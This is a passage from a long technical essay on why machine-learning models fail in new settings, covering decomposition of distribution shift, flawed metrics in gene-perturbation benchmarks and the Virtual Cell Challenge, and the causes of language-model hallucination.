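In an invented example, 80% of patients at the home hospital are young, compared with 20% at the new hospital. At the home hospital, the model is wrong for 10% of young patients and 30% of old patients. At the new hospital, it is wrong for 15% of young patients and 40% of old patients. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both age groups, so the shared mix is half young and half old.

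| Mix of patients | Error rates from | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 14% |
| Shared | Home | 20% |
| Shared | New hospital | 27.5% |
| New hospital | New hospital | 35% |

The error rises by 21 points, of which 7.5 come from relation shift and 13.5 (6 + 7.5) from the change in patients' ages.

With dozens of inputs, most combinations of values are too rare for counting to work, so Cai and colleagues train a second model, the domain classifier, to predict from the inputs alone which setting a case came from. They weight each home case by the estimated probability that it came from the new setting, and each new case by the estimated probability that it came from home, after adjusting for any difference in sample size. In the example, old patients at home get a weight of 0.8 and young ones 0.2, which turns the 80:20 mix into an even one. The two middle rows of the table show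 the weighted average errors. The method needs known outcomes from the new setting, but fewer than training a new model there would.

### Employment in West Virginia and Maryland

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on problems whose cause they already knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, and deliberately left out education. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

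In two other experiments, they trained models on samples that either included only people aged 25 or under or overrepresented them, and tested those models on the general population. They also compared two ways of training a network to classify land use from satellite images. The table shows how many percentage points of each drop in accuracy DISDE attributes to each kind of shift.

| Experiment | Input shift, home to shared | Relation shift | Input shift, shared to new |
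|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Trained only on people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, settings made hard to tell apart | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

In the Maryland case, relation shift accounts for about three-quarters of the drop, and its standard error is only about 1 point. When the researchers added education and retrained on West Virginia's data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Some of that gain may have come because education helps predict employment anywhere. Repeating the decomposition with education included would show whether the relation shift had shrunk. DISDE did not identify education as the missing variable.

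The two age experiments correctly show almost no relation shift. Adding people of all ages to the under-25 sample raised accuracy from 66% to 73%, and reweighting the unbalanced sample raised it from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues suggest collecting new data when the shared-to-new part is large and reweighting when the home-to-shared part is large. But reweighting worked in the unbalanced sample even though the shared-to-new part was larger. They acknowledge that the division between the two parts is somewhat arbitrary.

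In the satellite experiment, the training images dated from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. One of the two networks had extra training to make its internal features similar in both periods. This removed most of the input shift but created a relation shift of 5.29 points, and the network did no better than the other on the new images. Both networks received the same images, so the relation shift does not mean that the images lacked a variable. The network with extra training had apparently discarded information that the other kept. Researchers who measure relation shift in a model's internal features can therefore mistake a poor representation for a missing input.

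DISDE works only with errors that can be averaged over individual cases, which excludes the AUC because it compares pairs of patients. DISDE also fails if the two settings have no inputs in common.

### What others have built on the method

The relation-shift figure is an average, so a rise in error for some people can cancel a fall for others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) addresses this with a method that searches for subgroups in which the model's performance has dropped sharply, then looks for the variables behind the drop. An expert decides in advance how large a subgroup and a drop must be to matter. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) divides a drop in performance among individual variables.

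Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains two classifiers to tell the settings apart, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and outcomes. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the outcomes add no information about the setting, so the second classifier should do no better than the first. Any advantage it has measures relation shift. A badly trained input-only classifier can inflate this measure, but Oda proves that the overestimate is no larger than the gap between that classifier and the best possible input-only classifier.

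Other researchers have applied DISDE to new problems. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses it to study a general-purpose model for tabular data. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) adapts it to panels of language models that stand in for consumers. Such a panel may represent the wrong mix of people, or its answers may differ from those of real people of the same kind.

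### One hidden variable, several shifts

DISDE reports input shift and relation shift separately, but a single hidden variable can cause both. Suppose 50% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a cough. Whether or not they cough, 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung disease. Two towns differ only in the share of people who smoke, and their clinics do not record smoking.

| | Town A | Town B |
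|---|---|---|
| Smokers (not recorded) | 20% | 60% |
| People with a cough | 18% | 34% |
| People with lung disease | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Lung disease among people with a cough | 12% | 17.9% |

The towns differ in the input, the outcome and the relation between them, although smoking has the same effect in both towns. If the clinics recorded smoking, the relation shift would disappear, because a smoker with a cough has a 20% risk in either town.

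*When Shift Happens* argues that such hidden confounding is common and that it explains why special training methods often fail in new settings. Many of these methods look for a relation between inputs and outcome that holds in every training setting, but an unrecorded confounder can make that relation differ between settings.

The paper's argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Y be the outcome, Ŷ the prediction, F the features the model extracts from the inputs, and E the setting. A vertical bar means "for a given value of". Then

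I(Y; Ŷ) = I(F; Y | E) − I(F; Y | Ŷ) + ½ [I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | F) + I(F; E) − I(F; E | Y)]

The first term is the information the features carry about the outcome within each setting, and the second is the part of that information the prediction does not use. The bracket contains the shifts in the outcome, in its relation to the features, in the features, and in the features of cases with the same outcome. *When Shift Happens* claims that under hidden confounding the bracket is zero if the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs, and that developers should therefore learn the relation within each setting instead of looking for one that holds everywhere. The formula is correct, but the bracket is negative rather than zero if an outcome is equally common everywhere but its relation to the features differs.

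The paper also estimates these shifts in eight datasets and finds all of them in each. In seven, the estimated relation shift is about 2, which is impossible because a yes-or-no outcome carries at most 1 bit of information. The other three estimates imply a more plausible value. With the raw inputs X in place of F, the relation shift must equal I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E). For a dataset on food stamps, this is 0.030 + 0.126 − 0.108 = 0.048, not the reported 2.118. The same calculation gives positive values for all eight datasets, so several shifts may well occur together, as the paper finds. That does not prove hidden confounding, because changes in measurement could have the same effect.

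XGBoost, a tree-based method, averaged 77.0% accuracy in new settings when trained on pooled data without special measures. Three methods designed for new settings averaged 72.3%, 64.9% and 63.1%. These averages come from randomly chosen training options, which may have put the special methods at a disadvantage. But Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tuned 19 methods on 15 tasks and also found that no special method consistently beat the ordinary ones. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for medical images, although they saw limited gains in some tests on patient records over time.

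*When Shift Happens* advises adding informative covariates, which reflect the hidden confounder but do not affect the outcome. In its simulations, adding them reduced both the error and the relation shift. The evidence from real data is weaker. XGBoost's accuracy in new settings was 69.9% with only clear causes of the outcome as inputs, 76.7% with possible causes added, and 77.0% with all inputs. Almost all of the gain came from the possible causes, and a neural network did slightly worse with all inputs than with only the clear and possible causes.

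### Good averages that hide failures

Gardner and colleagues found that models that were more accurate in their original setting were usually more accurate in new settings too, with a correlation of 0.81. This supports choosing the model that does best in the original setting, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pattern can fail to hold within parts of the new data.

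Salaudeen and colleagues' algorithm, OODSelect, compares thousands of models trained on data from one setting and searches data from a new setting for cases on which the models that did best in the original setting tend to do worst. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test cases. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. For example, chest X-ray models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

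These percentages do not show how much worse the model is. If it is 1 point less accurate than a rival on 75% of patients but 10 points more accurate on the rest, it is still ahead by 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 points on average, and a hospital might reasonably prefer it. An algorithm that looks for unfavourable subsets may also find some by chance. The finding is most convincing when the patients in a subset share a recognisable condition. The researchers also set aside the cases that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing shortcuts with cases that are simply hard.

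### Relation shift is invisible without outcomes

Hospitals often want a warning that a model may be unreliable before they know how their patients fared. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for this purpose. A PFN is a model pretrained on millions of artificial datasets that can predict new cases from a table of labelled ones without further training. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the PFN to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on known cases from the home data. These two aims conflict when the new batch resembles the home data, so the monitor raises an alarm if they barely conflict.

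To test the monitor's limits, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the outcome labels in ten datasets without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine datasets, the monitor's AUC for telling altered batches from unaltered ones stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. It rose on the tenth only because the sampling procedure had slightly changed the inputs.

No monitor that uses only the inputs could have succeeded, because its result stays the same when the inputs do. The fertiliser model, whose best slope differed between regions, would also fail without triggering an alarm. A clinic that moved its model from Town A to Town B would notice more coughing, but that would not show whether the meaning of a cough had changed. Alarms can also be false. After one real shift, in data on diabetic patients' readmissions, the PFN became about 2 points more accurate, yet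 the monitor raised an alarm for at least 92% of batches.

A modest number of labelled cases may be enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy. With 200 cases from Maryland, the standard error of the model's accuracy would be about 3.4 percentage points, so a fall from 70% to 61% would usually be detectable. Estimating how much each part contributed to the fall would take more cases.

### Why a failed transfer does not identify the cause

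A model can fail in a new setting even if its inputs contain everything it needs. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that models come to rely on features such as an image's background even in easy tasks they could solve without them. If a flawed benchmark rewards this kind of shortcut, the model will fail wherever the shortcut stops working, just as it would if a variable were missing.

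Faulty labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested models on coloured digits, with colour as a shortcut. When few training labels were wrong, models that were more accurate in their original setting also did better in a new one, but when many were wrong, the more accurate models did worse in the new setting. Labelling rules may also differ between settings, as they did for the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and Indiana. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports large drops in performance when models move between four public collections, and identifies both label quality and differences between the collections as problems.

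A successful transfer also does not show that the inputs are complete. If the baker opens a second shop in a town where an unrecorded market is also held on half of all Saturdays, his model will do equally badly in both towns. The missing market calendar causes no relation shift, because the market is equally common in each town.

To find the cause of a failed transfer, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They can have the same doctors label scans from both hospitals to see whether the hospitals had defined the disease differently. They can also balance the training data so that the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label, which nearly closed the performance gap in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia experiment. If a gap remains after both steps, a missing variable becomes more plausible, and researchers can test candidates such as how ill each patient was.

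## Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

In cell biology, researchers have tested both causes, proxy metrics and missing variables, on the same failure. Large models trained on data from millions of cells still struggle to predict how a cell will respond to a change in one of its genes, and very simple rules often do as well or better.

A cell uses a gene by copying it into molecules of RNA, and biologists call the amount of RNA the gene's expression. They can lower a chosen gene's expression with a technique called CRISPR interference, or raise it with a related technique. They call either change a perturbation. In a typical experiment, they perturb a different gene in each of many groups of cells, then count the RNA from thousands of genes in each individual cell. Control cells go through the same procedure with a version of the tool that targets no gene.

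Altering one gene can change the expression of many others. A model has to predict the expression of every measured gene after a perturbation that does not appear in its training data. The goal is to find promising perturbations, for example to identify targets for new drugs, without running every experiment. The 19,264 genes measured in one widely used dataset could be altered in about 186 million different pairs. Expression counts from one cell are noisy and mostly zero, so researchers usually average over all cells with the same perturbation before they score a prediction.

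### Seven models against simple baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tests five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other neural networks, GEARS and CPA. Of the foundation models, only scGPT and scFoundation were claimed to predict the effects of perturbations. The researchers added a linear step to the other three to turn their output into expression values.

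Their first test used cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The researchers repeated this with five random splits. One baseline always predicted no change from the control cells. Another, the additive baseline, summed the effects of the two single-gene changes. If altering gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and altering gene B lowers it by 0.5, this baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline.

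The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, where a pair of genetic changes has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers found interactions in only 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. No model was better at finding them than the baseline that predicted no change.

A second test covered single genes that nobody had altered in the training data. GEARS handles such genes with a database of what each gene does, while foundation models are supposed to have learned how genes relate. CPA was not designed for this task and scFoundation did not fit the data, so the researchers left both out. None of the remaining models consistently beat a simple linear model or a null baseline that always predicted the average of the training perturbations. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia,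 2025) also reports that a simple baseline outperformed the leading neural networks.

Earlier comparisons used weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS on single genes with a no-change baseline, a method based on gene networks, and CPA, but does not list the training average among its baselines. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues add that the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. To be fair to the models, they asked the original developers to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the researchers kept the original version. Their test covered only four datasets, and they did not remove perturbations that had failed to change even the targeted gene.

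For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same expression whichever gene the biologists had altered, and the predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real results. Researchers call this lack of variation mode collapse. Squared error would produce it if the models' inputs did not distinguish the perturbations, just as it blurred GraphCast's storms. Mode collapse could also occur if the inputs were sufficient but using them reduced the loss too little.

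### Why measuring change against control cells rewards the average

Many papers in this field score a model by the correlation, across genes, between the predicted and the measured change from control cells. Suppose the measured change is the sum of a shift that all perturbations share and an effect specific to one perturbation. Let the two be unrelated across genes, with variances S and U. A baseline that predicts the shared shift every time then has a correlation with the truth of

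r = √[S / (S + U)]

If the shared shift varies four times as much as the specific effect, this is √0.8, or about 0.89. These predictions are identical for every gene, so a biologist could not use them to choose between two genes.

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, measured this shift in ten datasets and compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with the average of all perturbed cells. When they included every gene in the correlation, the average scored highest in all ten. The models' scores also depended on the size of the shared shift, with correlations across the datasets of 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT.

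A shared shift can have several causes. Biologists often alter genes with related functions, which have related effects. In one dataset of retinal cells, many perturbations also seem to have damaged chromosomes, which stops these cells from dividing. As a result, 46% of the perturbed cells were in G1, the growth phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of the controls. When Viñas Torné and colleagues selected perturbed cells to match the controls' phases more closely, the models' scores fell significantly. The models do not receive the phase as an input, so phase is an unmeasured variable that raised scores rather than lowering them.

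In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by changing the shift directly in two real datasets. They moved the control profile closer to the average perturbed profile or further from it. The further away it was, the better the average scored, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.58. Having few control cells had a similar effect because researchers subtract the same control average from both the prediction and the measurement. Any chance error in that control average appears in both and makes them look more alike.

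### Why squared error can favour predicting no effect

The average of all perturbed cells also scores well on squared error, which does not depend on the control cells. To find out how well a good prediction should score, Mejia and colleagues split the cells that received each perturbation in half and used one half to predict the other. They call this positive baseline a technical duplicate. In one dataset, with 32 cells in each half, it had a larger squared error than both the average of all perturbed cells and the average of the controls.

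An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a perturbation changes only 25 of 8,192 genes, by 1 unit each, and each gene's expression varies between cells with a standard deviation of 1. The measured average of 32 cells has a noise variance of 1/32 for each gene. The duplicate has the same noise variance, so its expected squared error is 2/32 for every gene. The average of all perturbed cells includes so many cells that its noise is negligible, so its expected squared error is 1/32 for an unaffected gene and 1 + 1/32 for an affected one.

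| Prediction | Total squared error, all genes | Total squared error, 25 affected genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all perturbed cells | 281 | 25.8 |
| Technical duplicate | 512 | 1.6 |
| The exact true effects | 256 | 0.8 |

The average has much larger error than the duplicate on the genes that matter, but its total error is smaller because it adds no noise to the other 8,167. Statisticians call this a bias-variance tradeoff. The duplicate would have the smaller total error only with more than about 330 cells in each half.

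Predicting the exact true effects still gives the lowest expected squared error, but the margin is only 9%. A model that got all 25 changes right but made errors of about 0.06 units on the other genes would score worse than one that predicted no specific effect. *Needles in the Haystack* likewise attributes much of the disagreement between developers and independent testers to the tiny fraction of genes that change meaningfully.

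### What the recalibrated metrics changed

Both research groups used the average perturbed cell as the reference instead of the control cells, which removes the shared shift. A baseline that always predicts the average then predicts no change and gets no credit. ekernf01 gives another reason for this choice in *Mean squared error for estimates of differential expression*. When an experiment has few controls and many perturbed cells, an average over the perturbed cells can be the more accurate estimate, even though it is biased.

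With the new reference, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that every method did poorly on unseen single genes, with scGPT marginally ahead. The old metric had therefore hidden a real failure. They also found that scGPT's predictions could be used to partly identify which unseen perturbations would cause severe chromosome damage, with an AUC of 0.73, while no other method did substantially better than chance.

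Mejia and colleagues also changed how much each gene counts. They calculated how strongly each gene's expression under one perturbation differs from its expression under all the others, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, and squared them to get the weights. A gene with a tenth of the highest rescaled score therefore gets a hundredth of the highest weight. Predicting the average can never score above zero on the resulting version of R², but this is true by design, so it doesn't show that the metric is any closer to the goal. There is better evidence in one dataset, where the technical duplicate came last on ordinary squared error but first once the genes were weighted.

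They then retrained GEARS with the weighted error as its loss. On pairs of genes, its median weighted R² rose from −0.07 to 0.56, close to the duplicate's score, and its predictions varied almost as much as the real results. The inputs were the same, so much of this failure came from the old loss. However, the comparison included only the two averages and the duplicate as baselines, not the additive baseline, which had beaten every model in the tests by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

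The new loss helped much less on unseen single genes, where a model cannot combine effects it has already seen. There, the retrained GEARS beat the average only on the 5% of perturbations that affected the most genes. The researchers work for Shift Bioscience, which announced through Drug Discovery News (2025) that such models consistently outperform key baselines on well-calibrated metrics. The announcement concerned a later study, but the results for GEARS on unseen genes do not support so broad a claim.

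The weighted metric barely penalizes a model for wrongly predicting changes in genes with small weights, even though following up those false predictions wastes biologists' time. Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, accepts that the new metrics rank models better but objects that they depend on the dataset. If researchers calculate the reference from all the perturbations, information about the test cases leaks into the metric. If they use only the training perturbations, scores from different splits of the data are not comparable. Palla also doubts that predicting differences between perturbations is what users ultimately want, since they hope to replace the whole experiment.

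### The Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation, held a public contest on this task. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, over 1,200 teams submitted results. The organisers had measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells with 300 perturbations, at roughly 1,000 cells each, and they scored predictions on three metrics:

- The differential expression score assessed whether a model identified the right set of affected genes.
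- The mean absolute error was the average gap between predicted and measured expression over all genes.
- The perturbation discrimination score assessed whether each prediction was closer to the result of its own perturbation than to the results of others.

The discrimination score was meant to expose mode collapse. *PerturBench* (2024) had earlier proposed rank-based metrics for the same purpose.

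Almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, and the organisers penalised all of these models equally, however large their errors were. The leading teams focused on the other two metrics.

With no penalty for large errors, teams could exploit the way the discrimination score measured distance, which was to add up the absolute gaps between predicted and actual changes over all genes. Suppose perturbation A changes two genes by 4 and 1, while perturbation B changes them by 1 and −1. A model predicts 1 and 0.25 for A, which is the right pattern at a quarter of the right size. The distance to A is 3 + 0.75 = 3.75 and the distance to B is 0 + 1.25 = 1.25, so the prediction counts as a better match for B. Multiplying the prediction by 40 gives 40 and 10, ten times too large. The distance to A is now 45 and the distance to B is 50, so A is the closer match. A team unsure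 of an effect's size is therefore safer exaggerating it.

The third-placed team, which had published an analysis of this behaviour, scaled its own predictions to improve its discrimination score. Arc Institute does not consider the property a fault in itself and points out that teams still needed real biological signal to identify the affected genes. That seems fair, because multiplying a prediction cannot correct a wrong pattern. But the exaggerated predictions are useless to anyone who needs to know how much a gene's expression will change, so this part of the score rose without the predictions becoming more useful.

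The organisers thought it unfair to change the rules during the contest, so they added a Generalist Prize instead. They took the 50 final entries that scored highest under the original rules and ranked them on seven metrics, the original three and four new ones. The prize went to the team with the best average rank, from the company Altos Labs. Averaging the ranks makes it harder to win by exploiting one metric, but teams still had to do well under the original rules to qualify. One of the new metrics was also a correlation between predicted and measured changes, which rewards predicting the average if researchers measure the changes from control cells. The organisers concluded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all the metrics.

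Scores based on lists of affected genes have another weakness. Many models predict one average profile for each perturbation, but the scoring software compares groups of cells, so researchers copy the profile to make a group. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the significance test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times as large as with a single copy. A statistic of 0.5, which could easily arise by chance, becomes 3.8, which looks highly significant.

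They compared eight methods on six datasets, and 67% of perturbation-gene combinations passed the test. They also scored each method by its precision, the share of its listed genes that are on the measured list. When they lengthened the lists from 50 genes to up to 4,000, the method with the highest precision changed in 87% of comparisons. For the other three metrics, the top method changed in at most a third. The winning Challenge team also repeated its outputs to meet the requirements of the differential expression score, so the same problem may have affected some Challenge results.

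### A change of metric in drug-response prediction

The choice of metric also affects models that predict responses to drugs. Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, used expression data from one type of human blood cell treated with 14,026 compounds. They tested six models, each on compounds whose central structures did not appear in its training data, and scored them with two weighted versions of squared error. One gives more weight to genes that vary little. The other is the official metric of a prediction contest, which uses the weights proposed by Mejia and colleagues and so emphasises the genes that each compound affects most.

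| Model | Error, steady genes emphasised (rank) | Error, contest metric (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, chemical properties only | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network with data on similar compounds | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average response to similar compounds | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear model, chemical properties | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear model, fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
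| Average response to all training compounds | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

A linear model ranks first under the first metric, which makes the neural networks seem not worth the effort, but it ranks fifth under the contest metric, where the neural networks win. Bisht and Agarwal overstate this change when they call it an almost complete reversal. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.2, so they are nearly unrelated rather than opposite, and most of the change comes from two models. The neural networks' contest scores also come from only two test splits, compared with five for the first metric.

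The result supports the claim that the choice of metric can determine which model a developer keeps. It is much weaker evidence that the failure was an illusion, because even under the contest metric, the best model's error is only about 8% lower than the error from predicting the average response.

### The number of cells as a missing variable

The number of cells measured for each perturbation may also be a missing variable in the Challenge data. Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) studied this variable in a related task in *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* Their models used the expression profile measured after a perturbation to predict how strongly the perturbation had changed the targeted gene itself. They based the label on the Anderson–Darling statistic, which measures how clearly two sets of measurements differ. They calculated it between perturbed and control cells in the same batch.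 It was not one of the Challenge's official metrics.

Statistics of this kind tend to grow with the number of cells, even if the effect stays the same. Suppose a perturbation lowers a gene's expression by half a standard deviation, and there are enough control cells to know their average almost exactly. The difference is then 0.5 × √16 = 2 standard errors with 16 perturbed cells, and 4 standard errors with 64.

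In held-out data from the Challenge, a linear model using only the number of cells had an R² of 0.43. A model using four measures of the overall size of the response, such as the average and the largest change across genes, had an R² of 0.26. Adding those measures to the number of cells raised R² by only 0.002, so nearly all of their information overlapped with the cell count. Without that comparison, someone might have concluded from the 0.26 that strong responses are easy to recognise from their size.

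Shoeibi and Yousefi also tested Geneformer as a frozen representation, training a small model on its output without changing Geneformer itself. On Challenge genes absent from the training data, the small model had an R² of 0.15, compared with −0.02 when random numbers replaced Geneformer's output. They then applied it without retraining to two other experiments, one on retinal cells and one on leukaemia cells. Its predictions had correlations of −0.14 and −0.27 with the true labels, slightly worse than guessing.

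For these two experiments, the researchers calculated every label from a fixed number of cells, and the labels then had almost no correlation with the cell count (−0.01 and 0.04). A model that had learned to recognise the cell count would gain nothing from it there. A model could learn to do this because an average over fewer cells is noisier, so the expression profile contains clues to the count. But Shoeibi and Yousefi did not test this explanation. The experiments also used different types of cell, and of the 2,000 genes selected from the Challenge data, 22.5% were missing from one experiment and 28.5% from the other. A simpler compression of the expression data, without Geneformer, failed almost as badly, so the problem is not specific to foundation models.

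Turbine, the company that came third on the Challenge's generalist leaderboard, gave its model the number of cells per perturbation directly. Its paper *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) names this input as a key contributor to this result. In its summary, the company does not say how much the ranking would have changed without it. The second-place team used a similar input, based on the number of RNA molecules counted.

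### Biology or measurement

A cell count can reflect both what a perturbation does and how biologists ran the experiment. Turning down a gene that cells need may kill them or stop them dividing, which leaves fewer to count. But the count also depends on how many cells received each version of the tool and how many the laboratory processed. Those two numbers affect the precision of the measurement but don't change how the cells respond.

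In the Challenge data, perturbations with more cells had higher labels, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Biology could produce this positive correlation, as could measurement, even though one would expect a perturbation that kills cells to combine a strong effect with a low count. Perturbations do not work equally well in every cell, and Palla describes cells that escape the intended change. If switching down an essential gene kills the cells in which it works best, few cells will survive and the targeted gene will still be fairly active in them, which gives a low count and a low label.

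Researchers could separate the two by discarding Challenge cells at random until every perturbation had the same number, then recalculating the labels. If the original cell count no longer predicted the labels, the link would come from measurement. The near-zero correlations in the other two experiments suggest that it does, but those experiments differ from the Challenge in other ways, and the researchers had excluded perturbations with too few cells.

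If the count affects only the measurement, it is an omitted variable for the label but not for the cell's response. A model could use it to predict how many genes will pass a significance test, which would raise the model's score without teaching it anything more about the biology. Developers could still include the count in training, so that the model does not treat precise measurements as strong effects, and then set it to the same value for every perturbation when they make predictions.

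If the count reflects cell death, it carries information about the response. But biologists get the count only by running the experiment, so they cannot use it to avoid running one. Other unmeasured variables can raise the same difficulty. Viñas Torné and colleagues mention how effectively the tool altered its target and how each cell packages its DNA. Biologists can measure the packaging before they alter any gene, but they learn how well the tool worked only afterwards.

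### How much each cause explains

For pairs of genes, the metric seems to explain a large part of the failure, because retraining GEARS with a different loss brought its performance close to that of the technical duplicate. For unseen single genes, the metric explains much less. The old correlation made every method look better than it was, and a better loss improved the predictions only modestly.

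A test of one practical use of the predictions also leaves much of the failure unexplained. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang used the predictions of four models to work out which genes control which others. Only the newest of the four, Arc Institute's STATE, significantly outperformed a linear method trained on control cells alone. They then rescaled the predicted effects so that the distribution of their sizes matched the real one, which closed only about 40% of the gap in performance. They attribute the rest to errors in how the effects on different genes relate to one another, which rescaling cannot correct.

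The best evidence that the models lack information is a result from the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. A linear model that described each perturbation by its measured effects in a different type of cell consistently beat all the other methods on unseen genes. Its predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two cell types, as one would expect if those measurements supplied the missing information. Pretraining on unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit. In the comparison by Panagopoulos and colleagues, the best method overall was a random forest, a fairly simple combination of decision trees, with a database of known gene functions as its input. These results do not fully separate a missing variable from a shortage of training data, because measurements from another cell type are both a new input and more examples of perturbations.

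Cell count is the least well-supported explanation for the failure. The R² of 0.43 measures the share of variation explained in one specially constructed label. It doesn't show how much giving models the count would reduce their error in predicting whole expression profiles. Turbine's result is closer to the original task but is reported without figures.

None of these studies used the two-by-two design from the restaurant example. Mejia and colleagues changed the loss and kept the inputs, while Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added measurements from another cell type but scored the results by unweighted error. Developers could find out whether each remedy works better with the other by training GEARS with and without those measurements, using both the old loss and the weighted one, and scoring all four versions the same way.

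Researchers would still have to agree on how to score the models. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on certain metrics in some recent benchmarks, and describes the question as open. Viñas Torné and colleagues would rather judge models by whether their predictions help to answer biological questions. For example, a laboratory looking for drug targets could have each model choose 20 genes from a list of untested genes, reduce the expression of those 20, and count how many have the desired effect. The average of all perturbed cells could not be used to choose genes, because it predicts the same result for every gene on the list.

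## Language models and research agents

Language models also fail persistently in ways that could come from missing information or bad scoring. They confidently state false answers and repeatedly fail certain coding tasks. When they work as research agents, planning and running their own experiments, they often miss the mechanism that produced the data.

### Facts too rare to learn

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

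Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays do not, so a model can learn only the ones in its training text. If that text usually gives a date when it mentions a birthday, a model that imitates it will also give a date for a person who does not appear in the text, and that guess will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

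The number of facts that appear exactly once indicates how often this will happen. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in a text appear only once, then roughly 20% of further mentions will concern people who have not come up before. For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share whose fact appears only once, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. With s = 0.20, E = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms add up to about 0.02, so a model with δ = 0 will be wrong at least 18% of the time.

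This bound holds even if the training text contains no errors, but it does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and says "I don't know" to every other question never hallucinates. Its δ is large because it does not imitate the text. Training after pretraining can move a model's behaviour in the same direction.

An obscure birthday is like an omitted variable because neither the question nor the training text contains it. A web search can supply it, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. Models also give false answers when the question contains the needed information. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the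 word out first and got the right answer, so DeepSeek-V3's error came from poor representation of the word.

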